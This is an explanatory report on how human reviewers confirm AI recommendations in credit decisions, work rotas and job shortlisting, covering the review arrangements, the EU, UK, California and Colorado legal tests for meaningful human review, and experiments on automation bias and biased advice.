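# Human review of AI recommendations in credit, work scheduling and candidate screening

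## How does a human-confirmed AI recommendation work?

In a human-confirmed AI recommendation, software proposes a decision about a person, and someone has to agree before it takes effect. Lenders use this process to decide on loans, shops to plan shifts, and employers to choose whom to interview. Software can sort four hundred job applications in the time a recruiter needs to read one, and the recruiter is meant to catch its mistakes. Whether the recruiter catches any depends on what they know, what they see and what they have the power to change.

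The *recommendation* is the score, rank, proposed decision or proposed schedule that the software produces before anybody acts. The *review step* is the point before action at which a person, the *reviewer*, must confirm, change or reject the recommendation. Similarly, California's No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 covers software that "issues simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", according to the National Law Review, where that output assists or replaces human discretion.

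### From data to appeal

In an invented example, a woman asks her bank for €10,000 to replace her car. The bank gathers her application form, her account history and a file from a credit bureau. A model, which is a formula fitted to the records of earlier borrowers, turns this data into a score, here an estimated 12% chance that she will not repay. Such models are often conventional. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks. For credit scoring, these banks mainly used decision trees, which split applicants repeatedly by simple tests on their data, and none let a model keep learning after deployment.

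The bank turns a score into a recommendation by setting a cut-off. Suppose it earns an amount *g* on a loan that is repaid and loses *L* on one that is not. If the applicant's default probability is *p*, lending is profitable on average when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL*, or when *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). If *g* is €1,000 and *L* is €9,000, the cut-off is 10%, so the recommendation for an applicant at 12% is to decline. If the bank stood to earn €1,500, the cut-off would rise to about 14% and the same applicant would pass. Real lenders add further rules, on affordability for instance, but the cut-off still reflects the bank's margins and appetite for risk, so a reviewer would be wrong to read "decline" as a finding about the applicant.

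A loan officer then opens the case. The screen shows the score, the recommendation and perhaps the factors that weighed most. The officer can also open the *primary evidence*, which is the underlying material about the person, such as payslips, rather than the software's score or summary. The payslips show that the applicant was on parental leave during the three months of low income that raised the score, and is now back on full salary. The officer approves the loan. This is an *override*, a decision that departs from the recommendation. If the officer had confirmed the recommendation, the applicant would have had an *adverse outcome*, a decision that refuses, reduces or worsens what a person sought or had.

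The bank then takes the action (paying out or refusing) and sends her a notice of the result. If she objects, she can ask for an *appeal*, a reconsideration that the affected person requests after the decision. Unlike a review step, an appeal also requires her to know that something went wrong, believe that objecting is worth the trouble, and do without the car in the meantime.

The same stages exist in the other two uses, though they look different there.

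| Stage | Weekly shop rota | Shortlist for a job |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Staff availability, contracts, past sales by the hour | CVs, forms, test answers |
| Model | A sales forecast, and a program that fits shifts to it | A formula that compares candidates with the job's requirements or with past hires |
| Score | Staff needed each hour; cost of each possible rota | A match score for each of 400 candidates |
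| Cut-off | Limits on wage costs and on hours per person | The top 20 |
| Recommendation | A draft rota for 25 people | A list of 20 names |
| Review step | The manager edits or approves the draft | A recruiter checks the list |
| Action | The rota takes effect | Invitations and rejections go out |
| Notice | Staff see their shifts in an app | An email to each candidate |
| Appeal | A worker asks for different shifts | A candidate asks for a second look |

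A manager approves a week's rota for 25 people with one click, rather than deciding on a single applicant. If the manager gives one worker Saturday off, another has to work it. The draft rota doesn't use the word "refuse", but a worker whose hours fall from thirty to eighteen has still had an adverse outcome. A recruiter reviewing a shortlist sees the 20 candidates who did well, but not the 380 who were left off and had the adverse outcomes.

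### Three arrangements that share a name

Companies use the term "human in the loop" for very different set-ups. In the fullest version, a person confirms every case. For example, a loan officer opens every file and must agree to each answer before the applicant receives it.

Referral is cheaper. The software approves everyone who scores below 6% and declines everyone above 15%, and an officer reviews only the cases in between. An officer therefore sees the application of the woman at 12%, but not that of a man whose mixed-up credit file has put him at 20%, so the officer's skill cannot help him. The referral rule determines which errors a person has any chance of finding, and no one reviews an error that produces a score outside the middle range.

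In the arrangement with the least human involvement, the software's output takes effect at once and staff open the file only if the applicant objects, so there is an appeal but no review step.

The usual terms do not separate these three arrangements well. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) distinguish human-in-the-loop, where people take an active part in the decision as it happens, from human-on-the-loop, where the system runs by itself while people monitor it and step in when needed. One of their examples of human-on-the-loop is a system that processes routine clinical trial reports and flags those it cannot handle, which is referral. Their third category, human-in-command, means that people keep ultimate authority over the system, and a bank could claim that under any of the three arrangements. Waiting for complaints has no label of its own, so people tend to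 use one of the others for it.

*AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank's fuller record of the meetings with the 13 banks, reports that a human in the loop "remains central" to the banks' processes, but that they interpret the phrase differently. In some cases, the human only explains a credit decision to a customer who asks. Small retail loans are the main exception to human decision-making, described as "sometimes" automated on one slide and "often" on another. Larger or riskier applications get more human attention, so a single bank may well use more than one arrangement. The banks reported all of this themselves, and the ECB did not check it.

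The confusion is greater in hiring, because employers themselves seem not to know whether a person or the tool makes the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. James and Capper (2026), in *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a law firm's summary of the results, write that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, while the evidence suggested that the tools were making decisions alone. A student who had applied for over 100 jobs described being rejected less than two minutes after applying for one of them. Even a careful review of that employer's shortlist by a recruiter could not have helped her. Some employers had candidates record a video interview after a test had ruled them out, so anyone who watched those videos was reviewing a case that had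 already been decided.

### How widely lenders and employers use such tools

Published figures run from 10% to over 90%, and most of the spread comes from what the surveys counted.

*Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (European Banking Authority, 2025) reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI, but this counts AI for any purpose, including taking minutes. It lists credit scoring among the uses without giving it a share. The ECB's documents allow a rough estimate. Ten of the 13 workshop banks used AI for credit scoring, but supervisors picked the 13 from banks that had reported using AI, so they don't represent the sector. The ECB adds that those ten were about 67% of all the significant banks (broadly, the large ones that it supervises directly) reporting such a use in production, which implies about 15 banks. Singh and colleagues draw on 2024 returns from 110 significant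 banks, so the share would be about one in seven, if both counts come from the same returns. That would still undercount the software recommendations that credit officers confirm. Banks have long scored applicants with logistic regression, an older statistical method, and confirming those scores is the same job, but Singh and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act treats the method as AI.

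British figures are more recent but no more specific. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator. Of the 196 respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed and that the results do not describe the whole sector. The survey also covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), most of the agents that respondents use recommend actions, while people decide and execute. Only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to do things such as approve customer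 outcomes, even counting planned deployments.

Work scheduling has the best data. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports that 24% of EU workers have their rosters or shifts allocated automatically, and 21% their tasks. The Centre, which is the European Commission's research service, surveyed more than 70,000 workers across all 27 member states in 2024 and 2025 (European Commission, 2025). *A new world of work*, from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that only 10% of workers say a computer programme "determines" their working times, even to some extent. The wording may explain part of the gap. A worker whose manager edits a software draft every Thursday could plausibly say yes to "automatically allocated" and no to "determines". Neither figure separates rotas that a manager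 confirms from rotas that go straight to staff.

Surveys of employers give even higher numbers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) draws on a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It found that 90% of firms in the United States, 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan used at least one of fifteen types of tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Tools for allocating work schedules are only one of the fifteen types, and the OECD itself attributes the high rates to its broad definition. The share is much lower when the question is narrower. A quarter of Europe's workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally make, according to a Visionary Analytics study for the European Commission cited by Euronews (Desmarais, 2025).

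Of the three areas, candidate screening has the weakest data on how many firms use AI. According to James and Capper, 70% of employers intend to rely more heavily on AI and automation in hiring within five years, but we can't work out from their intentions how many use it now. The ICO's information on thirty-odd employers shows how the tools work but not how many firms have them.

### Why require a person at all

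There are four common reasons for requiring confirmation, and they ask for different things. A reviewer can satisfy one and fail the others.

People usually think of human review as a way to correct errors. The reviewer has to compare the recommendation with the primary evidence and notice when they disagree, which takes time, skill and access to the documents. Two rates measure how well the reviewer does this. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and the *false override rate* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer with a detection rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2% corrects 20 of the wrong ones but wrongly changes 19 of the 950 correct ones, leaving the bank with 49 errors. In daily work nobody knows which recommendations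 are wrong, so an organisation can measure detection by planting *seeded cases*, test cases with a known wrong recommendation, among the real ones.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. A *rubber stamp* is a review step in which the reviewer confirms whatever the software recommends, regardless of the merits of the case. How often reviewers do this has to be measured, but some critics already regard human review itself as a mistake. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies therefore legitimize faulty government algorithms. He would move the main burden from individual reviewers to institutions.

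A second reason for confirmation is that people have facts the model lacks. The loan officer who rechecks the woman's application against the same account data will find the same three thin months and agree with the score. A payslip marked "parental leave" or a phone call would help. Similarly, a shop manager may know that an employee has an exam on Friday. To serve this purpose, the reviewer has to look outside the model's data, and the employer or lender has to provide a way for such facts to reach the reviewer. California's new act, which will govern disciplinary and termination decisions from July 2027, shows how easily a rule can blur the two purposes. According to the National Law Review, when an employer relies primarily on software output, a person must corroborate the decision using the same data "or other relevant information". A reviewer who uses only the same data may find a processing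 error but will not learn anything new about the worker.

Confirmation also makes someone answerable for the decision, so the reviewer needs the authority to reject a recommendation and the organisation needs to know who approved it. The OECD found that the concern managers using these tools raised most often was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), followed by being unable to follow the software's logic (27%). Legal 500 reports that the FCA expects senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems. Responsibility may instead fall on more junior staff. Kandikatla and Radeljić take the phrase "moral crumple zone" from the medical literature to describe a situation in which the people near a system absorb the blame for failures caused by its opaque behaviour. For example, a loan officer who has ninety seconds per file and no access to payslips is formally answerable for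 an error they could not have prevented.

The remaining reason, treating people as individuals, has little to do with accuracy. James and Capper cite a Totaljobs survey of 2,002 UK workers in which 62% felt uncomfortable applying for a job with an entirely AI-driven process. The 12% in the loan case comes from how earlier borrowers with similar data behaved, and an applicant may reasonably want somebody to consider her own file before the bank turns her down. The reviewer would then need to consider her case individually and be able to give a reason that refers to her, even where the recommendation is right. This purpose can conflict with accuracy. If a model were more accurate than any loan officer, a lender who cared only about errors would abolish the review step, while one who thought it owed applicants individual consideration would keep it and might have to accept some extra mistakes.

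## What does the law require of the person who confirms?

Under European data protection law and California's privacy rules, whether a decision counts as automated depends on a person's involvement. If a company's staff take a real part in its decisions, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Other laws, such as the EU's AI Act and two American state acts of 2026, require companies to provide a human reviewer or to equip one. A bank can be subject to both kinds of rule for the same loan officer.

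### Human involvement as a dividing line

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* summarises the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

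Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the regulation does not define that word. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading, which would let a bank avoid Article 22 by having a clerk confirm every decision automatically. They said human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but most of the later tests contain the same elements.

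The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed redrafting it as a list of conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. The new text would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal does not appear to have become law. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, October 16, 2026) describes Article 22 as still restricting such decisions.

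### When the score is already the decision

The 2018 guidelines concern the person at the end of the process. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on an earlier stage, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete incorrect entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

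The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The court reasoned partly that "decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR. It also relied on the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost every case. Finally, it saw that SCHUFA's position would leave a gap in people's protection, because the agency could refuse to explain the score on the grounds that it made no decision, and the bank that made the decision could not explain a score it had not calculated.

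A loan officer's signature on a refusal does not settle whether a human made the decision. If the officer follows the score almost every time, the agency's calculation may itself count as the decision, in which case the agency has to comply with Article 22.

The court did not say how often a bank must follow the score before it counts as relying on it "strongly". Suppose one bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with a low score, and another refuses 700 after its officers have read the payslips. The first looks much like the bank in the SCHUFA case and the second probably does not, but the judgment sets no cutoff between them. A high rate of agreement also does not prove that nobody checked, because the scores may have been right.

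The ruling's reach beyond credit agencies is also unclear. A bank that calculates its own scores is both the scorer and the lender, so the older test of whether its officer's involvement is more than token may be enough to decide its case. A software company that ranks applicants for an employer is more like SCHUFA, and the court's reasoning plausibly covers it too, although the court ruled only on credit.

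### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on February 5, 2026, and that the change is not retroactive. A lender may now generally let software decide alone if it informs the applicant and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

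Unlike the EU's text, the British one defines "solely". A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO, the regulator, explained what it thinks this means in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The draft has five criteria. The reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome;
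- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect. The ICO considers occasional spot checks insufficient, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. The work of the system's designers doesn't count as human involvement either, since they finished it before anyone applied. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

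In the referral arrangement from the car loan example, no officer saw the man whose mixed-up credit file put him at 20%. Under the ICO's draft, the decision about him was solely automated, so the bank owes him the safeguards. An officer handled the case of the woman at 12%. The safeguards don't apply to her if the officer's review was meaningful. If the officer only pressed "confirm", she is entitled to them too, but she may never learn this, because the bank is the first to judge whether its own review was meaningful. The ICO's evidence on recruitment suggests that many employers get this judgement wrong. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

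The fifth criterion is limited to the data "on which the decision was based", which in the woman's case were three months of low income. An officer could study those figures carefully, understand the model and have full authority to approve the loan, but still never see the payslip marked "parental leave". One of the ICO's examples has the same limitation. An HR manager warns an employee about lateness after reviewing only the records of an automated clocking-in system, and the ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. Those records would not show whether the employee had agreed a later start with a supervisor. The ICO might expect more where the missing facts are obvious, since it says its list of criteria is incomplete.

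The guidance may not be final. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the ICO opened its consultation on March 31, 2026, with comments due by May 29. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gives summer 2026 as the expected date for the final version, but there is no clear sign that it has appeared. A statutory code of practice, which courts would have to take into account, is not due to take effect until 2027. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described that code as forthcoming on November 9, 2026. The government announced on September 30, in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), that a new body, the Information Commission, had taken over the ICO's functions. Organisations that rely on the five criteria may therefore find that the wording changes.

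### California's privacy rules

California's privacy regulator draws a similar line. Its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 1, 2027, apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply where there is "human involvement", which has three requirements. The person must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. They must review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision. They must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

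The words "any other information" are broader than the ICO's fifth criterion and would include a payslip that the model never used. If the reviewer fails any of the three parts, a business that uses the technology for a significant decision, such as lending or hiring, has to warn people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. These duties affect banks less than employers, because the underlying privacy statute exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy law already covers.

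### Review as a duty in the EU's AI Act

A company cannot escape the AI Act by adding a competent reviewer, because the Act requires human oversight of every system that it classes as high-risk. These include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Software that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits is also on the list. (People who work through delivery or ride-hailing apps have separate rights to human review under the EU's Platform Work Directive.)

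Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
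- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the bank or employer that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs.

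None of this obliges a loan officer to confirm each recommendation before it takes effect. An officer who watches a dashboard of a thousand automatic refusals and can stop the system could arguably provide the oversight that Article 14 requires. The Act's rule for individual cases covers systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators evidently knew how to require case-by-case confirmation, but did not require it for credit or hiring.

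Article 14 is also limited because most of it covers what the overseer is able to do. A bank can buy software with a working override button and train its officers to use it, and the officers may still never press it. Article 14 mentions automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. It sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that they must catch.

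These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them. They will apply to credit scoring and recruitment systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2, 2028. Until December 2027, a European bank's main obligations regarding its reviewer come from Article 22 and its financial supervisors' requirements.

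### California's "No Robo Bosses" Act

Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, requires a person to check certain decisions before an employer takes them. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies *primarily* on the software's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using the software's own data or other supporting information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.

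The duty to corroborate covers only discipline and dismissal. A retailer in Los Angeles can use software to reject an applicant, or to cut a worker's hours for ordinary business reasons, without triggering this duty. Whatever the decision, the act also bars employers from using software to break labour or civil rights laws, to infer an employee's protected status, such as religion, or to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights. The act applies from July 1, 2027.

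This law is stricter than the others in one respect, because the reviewer's opinion can bind the employer. If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer could still dismiss the employee on other grounds, but could not use the score to justify the dismissal.

The act requires very little of the reviewer, however. It does not mention training or knowledge of how the software works, and it does not require the reviewer to be independent of the manager who wants the dismissal. "Corroborate" may also be a poor choice of word, since it describes a search for support. A reviewer who searches a personnel file for evidence supporting a low productivity score will probably find some, but testing the score would also require looking for evidence against it.

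Another weak point is that the act does not define "primarily relies", an omission the National Law Review notes. An employer who claims that the score was one factor among several would owe the employee neither corroboration nor the written notice that the act otherwise requires. The act partly deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once somebody has shown that the employer used such software for the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it complied with the act.

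Even this clause seems to contain a drafting error. It applies when an employer used software for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but the duties concern discipline and termination. According to the summaries of earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the bill once covered deactivation, which usually means shutting a worker out of an app. The legislature later dropped deactivation from the main provisions, so the word is probably left over from an earlier version. An employer could try to argue that the burden does not shift in dismissal cases, though a court may well read "deactivation" to include them.

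Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. The National Law Review adds that employees have no standalone right to sue under the act, but may try to bring claims through another California statute that lets workers enforce the state's labour code.

### Colorado's definition, element by element

Among these laws, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines the reviewer's job in the most detail. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, replacing an AI act the state had passed two years earlier. The new law covers decisions about lending, employment and several other areas, but not routine scheduling.

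A bank cannot avoid this act by having an officer confirm its software's recommendations. The act applies whenever the software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Examples include scoring, ranking and recommending. The act would cover the car loan even if a diligent officer had made the final decision, whereas Article 22 might not have applied in that case.

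"Meaningful human review" in the act has five elements.

**Authority.** The company designates a reviewer, who must be able to approve, modify or override the decision. A junior employee who can only pass doubts on to a manager would not qualify.

Colorado's act requires the reviewer to consider "relevant, available primary evidence". For the car loan, this would naturally include the payslips, so Colorado comes closer than the ICO's draft to requiring what would have corrected the mistake. But the act does not define primary evidence, and "available" is open to dispute. If the bank's form never asked for payslips, the bank could claim that none were available. The act does not clearly require the reviewer to phone the applicant and ask for them.

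**Training.** The reviewer must have training in how to conduct the review. The act does not prescribe the training's content or length, or require a test.

**Not defaulting to the output** is the only element that directly prohibits rubber-stamping, and it is the hardest to prove. An officer defaults to the output by agreeing with the software without opening the file, but not by agreeing after reading the payslips. A bank's records may show the same confirmed refusal in both cases.

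The reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the categories of data used, and the principal factors that produced it. The company does not have to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets. Developers must supply information about known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for the review, so a bank that buys its scoring software can get some of this information from the developer.

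The definition would make a good specification for a review step, but Colorado applies it to what this report calls an appeal. Someone who has had an adverse outcome can request a meaningful human review and reconsideration, which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not require a person to look at a recommendation before it takes effect. If a lender's software refuses 1,000 people and 30 of them ask for a review, the lender must consider those 30, subject to the commercial limit, but can let the other 970 refusals stand, however many are wrong.

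The act does not specify when a review would be commercially unreasonable. An employer with 380 rejected candidates might say it cannot afford to reconsider all of them, and a lender might say the same about small loans. The rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1, 2027 may clarify some of this, and draft rules already address reviewers, deadlines and records.

The act is due to take effect on the same day, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The attorney general enforces the act. For any action that starts before 2030, companies will first get 60 days to correct the violation if the attorney general considers a correction possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).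 The act gives individuals no new right to sue.

### The tests side by side

| Regime | Authority | Competence | Evidence | Timing | Covered uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Can change the decision | Competent to change it | All relevant data | Before the decision, if it is not to count as automated | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
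| UK GDPR Article 22A, with the ICO's draft | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Training and qualifications to understand the system | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | Before each decision takes effect | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| California privacy rules | Can make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | Before the decision, if it is not to count as automated | Lending, hiring, allocation of work, pay, dismissal and others |
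| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | Necessary competence and training; able to remain aware of automation bias | Not specified | During use, with no general duty to confirm each case | Credit scoring, recruitment, some allocation of tasks and others |
| California SB 947 | Not specified, but a negative finding bars use of the output | Not specified | The software's data or other supporting information | Before the decision | Discipline and dismissal, for the duty to corroborate |
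| Colorado SB 26-189 | Can approve, modify or override the decision | Training and information about the system | Relevant, available primary evidence | On request, after an adverse outcome | Lending, employment and others; not routine scheduling |

The most widely shared requirements are authority and competence. Five of the six regimes require a reviewer who can change the result and has some relevant knowledge or training, while SB 947 requires neither. Five also cover evidence, but the evidence specified ranges from the software's own data to everything relevant. The regimes differ most on timing. A bank could satisfy Colorado's act with a reviewer who starts work only after a complaint, but under the ICO's draft that reviewer would come too late to stop the original decision from counting as automated.

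None of the six defines how much a reviewer has to know, or how often a reviewer can agree with the software before the review becomes a formality. They don't set a minimum detection rate or require companies to measure one with seeded cases. They also don't specify whether the reviewer should look at the evidence before seeing the score.

The rules also do not specify how long a review should take. In a seven-hour day, a loan officer can spend ten and a half minutes on each of 40 files, or 90 seconds on each of 280. The officer may have the same authority, training and access to payslips in both cases. A regulator who objected to the 280 files would have to argue that 90 seconds is too short to read three payslips and a credit report, relying on general words such as "meaningful" in the British test or "necessary support" in Article 26.

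## Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

The laws described above assume that a person with training and authority will notice when a recommendation is wrong. In experiments, reviewers catch some errors, but biased advice also shifts their choices, and they reject much correct advice. The balance varies widely by task.

### Advice that discriminates

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment on people who make hiring and lending decisions for a living. First, in February 2023, 528 volunteers in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which represented doing a job. To simulate repaying a bank, they also received a small loan that tripled in value and decided how much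 to pay back.

The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third of them had no software, a third saw grades from the fair tool, and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate. HR participants earned more if an applicant they had picked was good at arithmetic, and bankers earned the amount their applicant had repaid.

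Despite the warning, participants followed the discriminatory tool as often as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely. When the tool put one applicant two grades above the other, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance.

A weak influence can still change who gets hired if it always favours the same group. For example, a recruiter who chooses 1,000 times between an equally suitable man and woman, and picks the man 55% of the time, would select 550 men and 450 women. In the experiment, participants' oversight did not cancel out the generic tool's bias. Those who used it favoured men and discriminated against Italians, while those with the fair tool showed no gender gap and those without software favoured women.

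Participants also had their own biases. Before choosing, 51% said they preferred male applicants and 60% said they preferred Germans, with Germans and Italians each tending to favour applicants from their own country. These stated preferences affected choices by about the same amount in all three groups. The fair tool reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines.

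The Commission has summarised this experiment in two ways that seem to conflict. In March 2024, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a post from a team at the Centre, reported that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice" and did so in line with their own discriminatory preferences. Ten months later, a post announcing the final report, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), stressed that they were "just as likely" to follow a tool whether or not it was fair. The 55% figure supports the 2024 statement, and the lack of a difference between the two tools supports the 2025 one. The experiment also found that the biased tool changed which applicants the professionals chose, though someone who read only the 2024 post might conclude that such a tool does little harm when people ignore it.

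The discriminatory advice may also not have been a mistake in the ordinary sense. The generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 92% against 85%), although the researchers did not test them on a separate set of people and say they may have overestimated how well the models would generalise. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either tool every time. A participant who refused the generic tool's advice was therefore often giving up money to be fair, which is a different task from noticing that a payslip contradicts a score.

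In an American experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 shortlisting decisions by 528 US residents recruited online. Participants had four minutes per decision to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The researchers had matched these four for quality, using ratings from other volunteers. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them set the level of bias.

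For high-status jobs, participants with no recommendations chose more White than non-White candidates 49% of the time. This share rose to 75% with a moderately biased tool, which favoured White candidates in about 74% of cases. It was 90% when the tool recommended only White candidates and 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices substantially in some of these conditions.

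The four main candidates were equally qualified, so any single shortlist was defensible and participants lost nothing by following the tool. The 90% therefore does not imply a detection rate of 10%. The bias only becomes visible across many shortlists, and a recruiter who checks them one at a time is unlikely to see it. Participants' attention was also limited. The researchers excluded 345 of 2,300 decisions (15%) because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the tool never recommended.

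The gap between 55% in Europe and 90% in the United States may come from differences between the tasks. The European applicants differed in age, income, education and interview score, which gave participants their own grounds for choosing. Those participants also had money at stake. The candidates in Wilson and colleagues' study were nearly tied, so participants could easily use the recommendation to decide between them. Neither team tested this explanation.

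### A more accurate tool and a less careful recruiter

Reviewers may stop checking a tool that is usually right. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. He hired them through a freelance platform for an hour's work at their usual rates, plus a bonus for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software job and judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers.

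The recruiters worked with no tool or with one that was right about 75%, 85% or practically 100% of the time, and the instructions stated its accuracy. They got feedback on the first 12 applications. The results below come from the other 32 applications, after Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Tool's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per application |
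|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | n/a | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Practically 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The clearest effect is on how much time recruiters spend. Those who knew their tool was wrong in 25% of cases spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those whose tool was wrong in 15%.

The evidence is weaker for Dell'Acqua's better-known claim that the more accurate tool led to worse decisions. Recruiters with the 75% tool made the right decision one percentage point more often, but a gap that size would arise by chance about half the time even if the tools were equally helpful. On a second measure, which gives more credit for correct decisions that the recruiter was confident about, the gap is larger and on the edge of statistical significance.

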